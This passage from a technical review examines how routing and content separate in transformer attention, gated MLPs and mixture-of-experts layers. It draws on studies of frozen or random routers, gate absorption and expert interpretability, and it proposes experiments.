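Independence also gives gates a wider range of effects than attention patterns. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose contents are the numbers 1 and 5. Its output is a weighted average, so it lies between 1 and 5 whatever the attention pattern. Suppose instead that two SwiGLU neurons have value projections of 1 and 5 and write to the same output vector. They add about 23.6 times that vector when both gate projections are 4, and subtract about 1.6 times it when both are −1. A single head can't amplify or reverse what it reads by changing its attention pattern. A layer can do so by shifting attention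 between heads with different OV circuits, as in the examples from Schug and colleagues, but then the reversal comes from the OV circuits.

The split between routing and content is safer for a single attention head than for a gated neuron. In an attention head, the pattern determines the proportions of the mixture, and the OV circuit determines everything else about it. In a SwiGLU neuron, the gate projection affects the size and sign of the output almost as much as the value projection does, at least when the gate is well open.

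Competition makes attention weights harder to interpret. An attention weight can fall because another token's score rose, whereas a SwiGLU gate falls only when its own projection changes. Expert layers mix the two arrangements, since experts compete for selection even when the router weights don't sum to one.

Newer attention designs are moving away from strict competition between tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found that 34 to 48% of attention goes to an empty slot, so the weights on real tokens add up to only 52 to 66%. That total varies with the query and acts as a graded gate on the whole head. Attention diagrams usually assume that the weights sum to one, and rescaling them to do so would erase this variation.

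## Whether routing and content can be trained or replaced separately

If routing and content are separate parts, engineers should be able to train or replace one without changing the other. A network might learn well with either part fixed from the start of training, or one trained model's routing might work with another model's content.

Routing and content can be trainable separately without being replaceable separately. Suppose two models each have a layer with two experts. In model A, expert 1 handles numbers and expert 2 handles names, while in model B it's the other way round. If we fix either router and train new experts behind it, they will learn to handle whatever the router sends them. But if we put B's router into A without retraining, every number goes to the expert for names. Renumbering the experts would fix this case, but not every kind of co-adaptation between the router and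 experts. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiments with trained gates are evidence only about separate training, because their value networks learned new weights behind those gates.

### Attention with frozen query and key weights

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style transformers with some parts held at their random starting values. In one version, Frozen-QK, the query and key weights never change. Another, MixiT, replaces the attention pattern with a random matrix that is the same for every text.

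The attention pattern can still change during training when the query and key weights are frozen. The matrix $W_{QK}$, which scores pairs of positions, is random and fixed, but the vectors it compares depend on the text and on weights that do train, such as the embeddings and the earlier MLPs. Even a random matrix gives high scores to some pairs of directions. If it gives a high score to direction $p$ in the query paired with direction $q$ in the key, earlier layers can learn to write along $p$ at the positions that should attend and along $q$ at the positions they should attend to. MixiT can't learn where to attend in this way, because nothing in the residual stream affects its attention pattern.

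The first two tasks in the table require the model to look things up in the text. In the retrieval task, the input lists up to 30 random pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to output the second. In the k-hop task, the model repeatedly finds the last occurrence of a token and moves to the token that followed it.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
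| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Ten-digit addition, accuracy | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses, accuracy | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikipedia text, log-perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, log-perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

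Frozen-QK solved the retrieval task by forming an induction head. One head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second layer used the result to find the right answer. MixiT failed at both lookup tasks but did as well as the standard model on addition, parentheses and sentiment. These last three tasks therefore don't seem to need attention that depends on the input.

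Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive at language modelling. This description is fair for the web text, where Frozen-QK's perplexity is about 12% higher than the standard model's, but generous for Wikipedia, where it is about a third higher. The Wikipedia gap is 0.29 in log-perplexity. For comparison, switching from ReLU to SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity by only 0.04 in Shazeer's experiments.

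Frozen-QK was also worse than the standard model at memorising random pairs, storing 2.25 bits per trainable parameter compared with 2.98. MixiT stored 2.18. Since Frozen-QK's attention depends on the text and MixiT's doesn't, the small difference between them suggests that the standard model's advantage comes mostly from training the query and key weights.

Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with frozen random query and key weights can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the text so far, provided the inputs are bounded. The theorem doesn't establish how many heads this takes or whether training would reach the solution.

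These results show that a model can learn useful routing without learning the weights that usually determine it. Routing still seems to matter, since MixiT did much worse at language modelling. The split between routing and content is also less clear in Frozen-QK, because the other weights learn to do part of what the QK circuit normally does. To explain the attention pattern, an analyst would have to look at what earlier layers write, because $W_{QK}$ itself is random.

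There is less evidence on gated MLPs. Dong and colleagues froze the MLPs' gate, value and output weights together, and the model still scored 99.89% on the k-hop task. This doesn't show how well a language model would do with only its gates frozen.

### Experts behind a fixed router

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) had already tried fixed routing in expert models. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, they replaced the router with a lookup table, fixed before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. The expert still receives the full residual vector, but the surrounding text doesn't affect which expert is chosen. They compared this method, called hash routing, with the Switch Transformer, whose learned router sends each token to the expert with the highest score.

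With 64 experts in a single layer, hash routing reached a perplexity of 23.16 on Reddit discussions, compared with 23.65 for the learned router and 24.90 for a model without experts that used the same amount of computation. Hashing's advantage grew with 128 experts, but the learned router did better when five layers had 16 experts each (23.00 against 23.21). It also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens.

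Performance depends heavily on what is hashed. Hashing the token's position in the text gave a perplexity of 25.07, no better than having no experts. To test how much a routing choice could convey, Roller and colleagues also hashed the next token, which the model was supposed to predict. Perplexity fell to 1.97 because the choice of expert revealed most of the answer.

Later work supports a weaker conclusion than "random routing is as good as learned routing". *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) trained GPT-2-sized models with eight experts per layer, two of which ran for each token. The paper tested two kinds of random router. One computes scores with a frozen random projection of the token's vector, and the other draws new random scores on every pass. The paper also tested using eight coordinates of the vector directly as scores, with no router weights.

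| Router | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|
| Learned projection | 26.7 |
| Frozen random projection | 27.0 |
| Eight coordinates used as scores | 27.4 |
| New random scores on every pass | 34.6 |
| No experts | 33.6 |

The frozen projection works for the same reason Frozen-QK does. The rest of the model can learn to produce vectors that the fixed router sends to useful places. Mohamud and colleagues found that, after training, tokens sent to different experts formed clearer groups in the eight routing coordinates than in other coordinates. New random scores give the model nothing stable to adapt to, and using them worked worse than having no experts.

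The main comparison left out the load-balancing loss, a training term that discourages routers from overusing a few experts. In a Llama-style model with 135 million parameters before the experts were added, this term lowered the learned router's loss from 2.842 to 2.821. It lowered the loss of the version that used coordinates as scores only from 2.838 to 2.833, so the learned router had the lower loss with balancing.

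Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, got less favourable results for fixed routing in models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. A standard learned router reached a perplexity of 32.76. A router that compares each token with a learned point for every expert reached 33.93, or 35.03 when the points were random and frozen. Hashing by position gave 36.04. They call this degradation graceful, but both fixed routers did worse than a model without experts, which reached 34.49 with the same computation per token. Having experts therefore gave no benefit when routing was fixed, although each result comes from a single run.

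A fixed router can also make learning slower and less reliable. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small transformers with learned routers solved modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number) in all five runs, after a median of about 10,000 passes through the data. With frozen random routing, four of five runs succeeded, after a median of about 27,500 passes. The fifth still performed at chance after 40,000 passes.

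### A race between fixed gates

The speed of learning may also explain which gates a ReLU network ends up with. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU networks with *gated deep linear networks*. In the latter, the experimenter sets the gates in advance, choosing which pathways are open for each example, and training changes only the linear weights.

Jarvis and colleagues' simplest task has four points in two classes. The first two coordinates form an XOR pattern, in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class, so no straight line can separate the classes. The third coordinate does separate the classes, by a gap of $2\Delta$. They set up two fixed-gate networks, one with a pathway for each class and the other with a pathway for each point. A ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons closely followed the loss curve of whichever fixed-gate network learned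 faster.

Which network learned faster depended on whether $\Delta$ was above or below $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. Below that value, the ReLU network learned like the four-pathway network and found a nonlinear boundary, even though a linear boundary would have separated the classes for any $\Delta$ above zero.

In a harder task, the network had to predict an object's properties in three contexts. The fixed-gate network that matched the ReLU network had one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two of the contexts. A network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly and didn't match the ReLU network. Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for this task and a single hidden layer, the matching set of gates is unique apart from symmetries such as reordering the neurons. With four or five contexts, each of the ReLU network's context pathways was open in all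 but one context.

In these single-layer examples, the same gates matched the ReLU network throughout training, which supports treating the gates as fixed while studying how the weights learn. But the gates that prevailed were the ones that let the weights learn fastest, so an explanation of the gates has to include the content. The tasks are also small, and Jarvis and colleagues chose the gates to match the ReLU network. Copying a ReLU network's own gates would always give a match, so their result is interesting mainly because so few pathways were enough.

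### Gates trained jointly and gates added afterwards

Fixed routing works when the rest of the network adapts to it, but the same adaptation could make trained routing and content hard to replace separately. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) describes how this could happen in expert layers. When a router sends a token to an expert, training updates both the router's weights for that expert and the expert's weights, so both accumulate updates from the same tokens. A router based only on clusters of tokens recovered much of this relationship but had worse perplexity than a learned router, so the learned router was using something beyond those clusters.

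In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) tested how well gates and models adapt to each other in attention by adding a small gate to a transformer with 31 million parameters. For each pair of positions, the gate computes a score that can reduce or remove the attention between them. Sparse attention uses gates like this to save computation by skipping most positions.

The first experiments used soft gates, which scale attention by a number between 0 and 1. Aquino-Michaels compared learned gates with frozen random ones, first when training the whole model with its gates, then when adding gates to a trained model whose other weights stayed frozen. The table gives average perplexity over three runs.

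| Other weights | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly with the gates | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Frozen after ordinary training | 37.29 | 46.86 |

Aquino-Michaels attributes the small difference in the first row to *routing absorption*, in which the rest of the model adapts to whatever gates it has, so learning better gates helps little. The model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, which may make this adaptation easier, but the experiments don't test that directly.

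Learned gates beat random gates on the frozen model, but they barely changed its perplexity, which was 37.32 without any gates. They may have learned to stay open, which would beat random gates without selecting anything useful.

The jointly trained models also did worse than the frozen model with random gates, which had never adapted to gates. Joint training may therefore have made learned and random gates almost equally bad, rather than letting the model compensate fully for random ones. Joint training also changed the model's query and key weights, which are themselves part of routing, so some of the compensation for the gates may have come from those weights, with little change in content.

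Training gates to imitate a finished model's attention is a better test of whether they can learn to select. After 1,000 steps of this training on the frozen 31M model, gates that kept 64 of 512 positions for each query gave a perplexity of 48.83, compared with 46.00 for an ideal mask that keeps the 64 positions with the largest attention weights. With 256 positions, the trained gates reached 37.57, close to the model without a mask. So new routing can work with old content, at least when it copies the old routing closely.

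### Similar gates, very different perplexity

Aquino-Michaels trained new gates to predict the ideal mask for two frozen models. One model was trained normally with dense attention, and the other was trained jointly with soft gates. Aquino-Michaels scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen positions and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

| Model | F1 of the new gates | Perplexity with the new gates |
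|---|---|---|
| Trained with dense attention | 0.842 | 48.6 |
| Trained jointly with soft gates | 0.804 | 601.6 |

The new gates were about equally accurate, but perplexity was 12 times higher on the jointly trained model. Aquino-Michaels takes this as evidence that the model's representations had come to depend on the gates it trained with.

However, the test also replaced soft gates with hard masks, which remove positions completely. The jointly trained model was trained without hard masks and may have relied on small contributions from many positions, in which case even a perfect mask would have damaged it. Running the model with its own ideal mask would distinguish this effect from errors in the new gates. Replacing its soft gates with other soft gates would avoid the problem.

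Aquino-Michaels also reports that removing the soft gates after joint training, or replacing their scores with noise, had little effect. These tests are closer to a real exchange, and their results suggest that the jointly trained model did not depend much on its particular gates. Hard masking therefore probably contributed more to the perplexity of 601.6 than a mismatch between routing and content did.

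Varying the gates during training didn't solve the problem either. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 37.32. A model trained with a new random mask on every pass had a perplexity of 78.19 when evaluated without a mask and about 104 with fixed random masks. Training with many masks seems to have made the model worse at attention in general, without making it robust to the choice of mask.

### Unfreezing a larger model

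Aquino-Michaels then tested how adaptation affects the value of learned gates in Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model. All 28 attention layers had soft gates, and each run trained the attention weights of a different number of layers for 5,000 steps.

| Attention layers allowed to adapt | Learned gates | Random gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
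| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

Perplexity with random gates fell as more layers adapted, while perplexity with learned gates stayed near 10. The large improvement with random gates is clearer evidence of compensation than the 31M results. Still, with eight layers adapting, perplexity was 66% higher with random gates than with learned ones. The comparison doesn't show whether training all 28 layers or training for longer would close the gap.

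In a separate test, only one layer was gated and trainable. Learned and random gates both reached 8.80, and the same layer trained without gates reached 8.70. Random gates in one layer may do little harm when the other 27 are intact, so this result is weaker evidence about absorption than the table.

These experiments show how a model adapts to gates it trains with. A model that can adapt to random gates might still fail if someone replaced them with another set without further training.

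### Exchanging the halves of two models

*DeepSeek-V4* comes closest to replacing routing separately from content in a large production model. When training became unstable, the engineers temporarily chose experts using weights from an earlier step, but ran those experts with the current weights. They report that this method, Anticipatory Routing, prevented sudden rises in the loss without harming performance. Slightly older routing choices therefore worked with current content, but both came from the same training run, and the model kept training throughout.

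Experimenters could test whether trained routing and content are interchangeable by making two copies of a partly trained model, training them further on different text, and swapping the routing or content of one into the other. The shared start would keep the copies' heads, neurons and experts in roughly corresponding places. Between models trained from separate random starts, a swap might fail simply because their heads are in a different order or because they represent the same information in different directions.

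The experimenters would then test four combinations without any retraining:

| | Content weights from A | Content weights from B |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weights from A | Original A | Mixed model |
| Routing weights from B | Mixed model | Original B |

If $L_{AB}$ is the loss with A's routing and B's content, and the other combinations follow the same notation, the average cost of mixing is

$$\frac{L_{AB} + L_{BA}}{2} - \frac{L_{AA} + L_{BB}}{2}$$

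Exchanging any large set of weights is likely to reduce performance somewhat. A control for this is to exchange whole heads, neurons or experts, keeping their routing and content together, and to change the weights by the same total amount. If performance drops much more when routing is separated from content, the two have adapted to each other. If the drop is about the same, the mismatch probably has little to do with the boundary between them.

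Running the test separately on attention, gated MLPs and expert layers would also help distinguish the three views. Researchers who accept the split should expect a small extra drop in performance in all three components, while those who treat gate and value as one object should expect a large one in gated MLPs. Those who think routing holds most of what needs explaining should expect a mixed model to usually give the answer of the model that supplied its routing on prompts where A and B disagree.

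An exchange of weights could still fail either because B's routing weights can't read A's residual stream or because B's routing decisions don't suit A's content. To tell these apart, experimenters could run both models on the same text and put B's recorded attention patterns, gate values or expert choices directly into A. If A works with the recorded values but not with B's routing weights, the problem lies in how those weights read A's residual stream.

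## What the choice of expert reveals in mixture-of-experts layers

A log of which experts the router selected for each token is easy to record but hard to interpret, because an expert's number doesn't show why the router selected that expert or how the expert processed the token.

### Routing with four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. Each expert's score is the dot product of its row in the router's matrix with the token's vector. For simplicity, let each expert's output be a single number.

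| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Softmax over all four | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Top two kept and rescaled | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert's output | 4 | −2 | not computed | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2), or about 2.4. Applying softmax only to the two highest scores, as gpt-oss does, gives the same weights.

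Suppose C would have produced 10. If a slight change in the input raises C's score from 0.9 to 1.01, C replaces B and the output jumps to about 5.6. An attention pattern can't jump like this, because softmax weights change smoothly with the scores.

### A coarser split than in attention

Freezing an attention pattern leaves a linear map. Freezing a router weight $r_i$ leaves a whole gated MLP:

$$r_i\, W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{val}}\,x\big)$$

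where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Take an expert with one neuron whose gate and value projections are both 2, and hold its router weight at 0.5. It contributes about 1.8 times its output vector. If both projections double to 4, it contributes about 7.9 times that vector, more than four times as much. To get a linear map, an analyst would also have to freeze the gates inside the expert, which raises all the problems of gated MLPs again. The experts in the path view of a ReLU network were simpler, since each computed a linear function.

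Training also shapes the router for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. One is the load-balancing loss, which discourages overuse of a few experts. A common version is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of routed tokens that expert $i$ receives, $p_i$ is its average router probability and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With four experts, perfect balance gives a loss of $\alpha$, and sending every token to one expert with near certainty gives almost $4\alpha$.

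In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the gradient of this loss doesn't depend on what the experts compute. The prediction loss does depend on it, but only for the experts that ran. In the example, training on this token would compare A with B but would not show whether C would have done better.

The balancing loss can also change which information the router uses. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in a simplified setting that the loss pushes the router to ignore any direction that all tokens share, since such a direction would send them to the same experts. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, but not in a model trained without the loss.

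A router's selection of an expert is weak evidence that the expert was the most useful one available. Yoon and colleagues tested this in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the router's choice of eight experts with 32 other sets of eight, and scored each set by the probability it gave to the token that came next. On about 79% of tokens, nearly every set did well. On the 7% where the alternatives did worst, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. It gave the correct next token an average probability of 40.2%, while the best set gave it 60.6%.

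That gap overstates the router's failure, because the best of 33 attempts will beat a typical one even if the differences are luck. But retraining only this router to choose the better sets more often slightly raised the model's success rate on competition problems, so part of the gap was real.

### What triggers an expert

A layer has far fewer experts than there are kinds of text, so each expert has to handle several kinds. Lasy and colleagues call this *domain specialisation* when the kinds are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, and *superposed specialisation* when they are unrelated. One expert in their results responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices.

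To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues asked which sparse autoencoder features lead the router to select each expert. They measured each expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat. In the four-expert example, A would drop out if its score fell below 0.9, so its margin is 1.1. C's score is 0.1 too low for it to be selected, so its margin is −0.1. They estimated how much each feature adds to an expert's margin and favoured features that add more when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't. They assigned each feature to at most one expert.

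A language model then described each feature in words, and Lasy and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 50 clusters by meaning. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 best features fell into. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B. One coherent domain should give 1, they argue, while random assignment would give about

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

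The counts make a single narrow specialty very unlikely, but an expert with a broad specialty could easily have a count above 1. With 50 clusters covering all kinds of text, features for anatomy and surgery could easily fall into different clusters. A better comparison would be the count for features known to come from one domain. The experts' counts are also well below the random figure, so their features are somewhat related.

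Two other results are evidence against experts specialising in broad domains. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its size, though some received far more than a proportional share from one source. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that much the same group of experts recurs across subject areas, with an overall Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in each of three models.

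### Describing the triggers in words

RouterInterp, the method Lasy and colleagues built on this analysis, uses 45 features per expert. For each feature, a language model is given passages where the feature is active, some of which the router sends to the expert and some of which it doesn't. The model combines its findings into one description of the expert. A second model then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages the expert handles, when the correct number is 15.

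Lasy and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One lists the 100 tokens that are most often routed to an expert. The other, from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), describes the expert in one sentence, based on the passages where its output is largest. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
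| Label from largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token list | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Much of the improvement on gpt-oss-20b comes from having a language model read whole passages, a method that scored 0.42 without any features. Grouping the passages by feature added the rest. In one version of RouterInterp, the descriptions identified 64% of an expert's passages, but fewer than half of the passages they flagged belonged to that expert. They are the best descriptions of routing so far, but an analyst couldn't rely on one to predict which expert a token will go to.

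The scoring model seems to be a reasonable judge. On 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

Lasy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict routing directly from the features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.73 with up to 128 active features per token and 0.19 with one. They take this as support for superposed specialisation, but the support is weak because a router could need many features to recognise a single topic, and an expert with several unrelated triggers might need only one feature for each.

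### Why unrelated features might share an expert

A linear router can easily send unrelated features to the same expert. If an expert's row is the sum of two perpendicular feature directions, either feature alone gives that expert a high score. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found in five models that tokens with similar vectors received similar router scores, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes did too.

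Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour such combinations. The first is that they reduce interference between computations. Text about spices rarely contains preprocessor directives, so an expert that handles both seldom has to do so at once. Two kinds of medical text are more likely to occur together, so the computations for them are more likely to interfere.

The other reason is load balancing. If a training batch contains only a few topics, the balancing loss still pushes the router to use every expert, so the router has to spread each topic across all of them. Over many batches, each expert receives small parts of many topics. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this argument, in which a model balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic.

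The interference argument is more general than the load-balancing argument. OLMoE trained on batches of four million tokens, enough for thousands of web pages, so the load-balancing argument applies to it only if the balancing loss was computed over much smaller pieces of each batch. Nobody has directly tested either argument, which would involve training matched models with different batch sizes and counting the clusters in each.

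### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues first trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as verbs, function calls and LaTeX superscripts, from the activations of 1 to 64 individual neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is largely devoted to the concept, but if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across them.

Across 12 models, classifiers did better with neurons inside experts than with neurons in ordinary MLPs, especially when they could use only one neuron. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, beat OLMo-7B, which has ordinary MLPs. Models that run a smaller share of their experts had cleaner neurons. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with small artificial networks.

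The comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result for each concept, which favours OLMoE because it has 1,024 experts to search, while OLMo-7B has 32 MLP layers. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. This filter may remove the examples that would have confused a neuron, and it can change the share of positive examples. If 90% of an expert's remaining tokens were verbs, a classifier that always answered "verb" would have an F1 of 0.95. Testing random groups of neurons from an ordinary MLP on equally filtered tokens would show how much of the experts' advantage is real.

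Even so, the tokens routed to an expert are the right ones for describing what its neurons do in practice, since the expert never processes the others. The result shows that neurons can be easy to interpret once we know which tokens reach them, but not that those tokens have anything in common.

### Whole experts as units

Herbst and colleagues next treated each expert as a unit and found the passages where $r_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the length of the expert's weighted output, was greatest. They gave a language model 20 of these passages and the tokens the expert promoted most, and had it write a one-sentence label for the expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 in three models.

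This doesn't contradict the 0.31 that the same method scored in Lasy and colleagues' test on OLMoE, because the two tests were very different. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering yes would score 0.67. They also drew the positive examples from the passages with the largest outputs, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage for which the router selected the expert. A label can describe an expert's strongest effects well but miss most of what the expert does. On Lasy and colleagues' harder test, 19% of the OLMoE labels scored exactly zero.

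Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect. They wrote 20 short texts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, each with a trigger word and a target that the expert should promote. For example, in "the elephant in the room", an expert for common phrases should respond to the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target in its layer, and it was sometimes the largest.

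Being in the top eight is a weak result, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token. On texts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected from choosing 8 of 64 at random. The contrast between these texts and the expert's own still shows that the labels predict when the router selects an expert, at least on clear examples. The experiment didn't remove any experts, so it offers less evidence about their effects.

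Herbst and colleagues also compared the tokens each expert receives with the tokens it promotes. They grouped the vocabulary into up to 5,000 clusters and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each set of tokens differs from the average for the expert's layer. With 5,000 clusters, an OLMoE expert that closes brackets in LaTeX formulas scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted, which suggests that it takes in almost any token but does one specific job.

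The low input score may be misleading, because it depends on which tokens the expert receives and not on the surrounding text. The letter C counts the same in a formula as in a surname, so an expert that responds only inside formulas could still seem to have broad inputs. RouterInterp's features reflect context, so applying them to this expert would show whether its trigger is really broad.

### Experts with a single neuron

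If each expert has only one neuron, its inputs and outputs are easy to compare. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies small models with 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers. The models use *cosine routing*, which projects each token's vector into 64 dimensions and runs the experts whose learned vectors are closest to it in angle.

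The design of these experts guarantees only that each reads one direction and writes one direction, though Ternovtsii and Bilak call them "monosemantic by construction". They inspected the words that each output vector promotes and judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, in subjects such as time, numbers or European capitals. Another 8% read one concept and wrote another, 12% handled very common tokens and fragments, and 65% were moderately mixed. The cosine between an expert's read and write directions averaged 0.157, so knowing what activates an expert usually isn't enough to know what it writes.

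The clear specialists have the expected effects. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts. Replacing its output vector lowered that probability by 46% and had no effect on unrelated prompts. The replacement gives better evidence about the expert's function because it leaves the routing into that expert unchanged. Shifting tokens towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, but it also changed the scores of every other expert in the layer.

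Some experts with readable outputs had no measurable effect. For example, blocking a number expert made no measurable difference because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. An expert's output vector alone doesn't show when or how often the model uses it.

These roles appeared even though how the routing was arranged made little difference to quality. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak had compared five arrangements, such as using 12 experts at once or four experts three times. Over 15 runs, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72. The finding covers only variants of cosine routing, not the linear and hash routers in the same study.

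Cosine routing doesn't create the specialists either. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained matched models with 256 larger experts per layer. Perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with a linear router, and the experts were about equally specialised. The practical advantage of cosine routing is that an analyst can look up which experts lie near a token. Ternovtsii and Bilak point out that this explains the choice of expert but not what the expert computes.

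Experts can divide the work in different but equally good ways, so these results don't mean that the experts within a trained model are interchangeable. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) shuffled the rows of trained routers, which sends tokens to the wrong experts. Performance fell whichever layer the researchers shuffled.

### How far the findings conflict

The studies measured different things, and most of their results can be true together. For example, an expert might have two neurons, one that responds to preprocessor directives and promotes code, and another that responds to spices and promotes ingredients. RouterInterp would find two unrelated triggers, while each neuron would look clean to Herbst and colleagues. If the code neuron produced much larger outputs, the passages with the largest outputs would all contain code. The label "preprocessor directives"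 would then score well on those passages but fail on ordinary passages about food.

| Evidence | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp's features | when the router selects an expert | what the expert then does |
| Classifiers on neurons | concepts that neurons detect among routed tokens | whether those tokens are related |
| Labels from largest outputs | the expert's strongest effects | its weaker but more common effects |
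| Output vectors of single-neuron experts | what an expert can write | when the router selects it |

Researchers still disagree about whether a whole expert has one job. Herbst and colleagues think most experts do, with some remaining superposition, while Lasy and colleagues think an expert combines several. On ordinary passages, the evidence favours Lasy and colleagues, since one-sentence labels did poorly there. But unrelated topics can need the same operation. An expert that closes brackets in formulas, computer code and citations would have triggers in several clusters and still have one job. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and their clusters can't rule it out because they describe only the inputs.

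### From single experts to paths

A single choice of expert may be too small a unit to interpret. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each token's vector into the part that affects the router's scores and a perpendicular part that can't affect them. The selected expert receives both, so the part that affects routing is also content. In six models, classifiers could use that part to predict the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Classifiers using the perpendicular part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75% of the time.

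Each layer's router relies on different information, so their choices are more informative together. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens whose top experts matched in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained words for cholesterol and sugar in several languages. Ye and colleagues agree with Lasy and colleagues that single experts respond to unrelated things, but conclude that whole paths through the layers are coherent.

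Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether these paths also predict what a model writes. They recorded the expert that a concept's words used most often at each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then raised those experts' scores while the model processed unrelated text. Sending the colon in a Python type annotation along the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as a random path did.

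Raising an expert's score also increases its weight, so Athmaram and colleagues varied the weight separately. At a weight typical of a top expert, the experts for religion made religious words 3.45 times as likely as normal, while random experts did not. The effect therefore depends on which experts are chosen as well as on their weight.

These results link triggers to functions, but only for some concepts. Religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and six other topics had no reliable effect. Even the religion path raised the total probability of religious words to only 0.8%, and the topic paths hardly changed what the model wrote. The religion effect was much weaker in OLMoE and absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the model itself had selected, they found no reliable loss specific to the concept.

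### A joint test of trigger and function

Forcing a concept's path shows that its experts can promote that concept. It doesn't show what the same experts do for their other triggers, which is the point in dispute. OLMoE would be a good place to settle it, since Lasy and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues both studied its experts. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Use RouterInterp's features to find an expert's separate triggers, and collect ordinary passages for each.
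2. Record the expert's weighted output on those passages and subtract its overall average. Check whether outputs for different triggers are as similar as outputs for the same trigger.
3. Remove the expert on each set of passages and record which next-token predictions get worse. As a control, remove another selected expert with a similar weight and output length.
4. Send the same tokens to a different expert at the same weight, to see whether this particular expert is needed.

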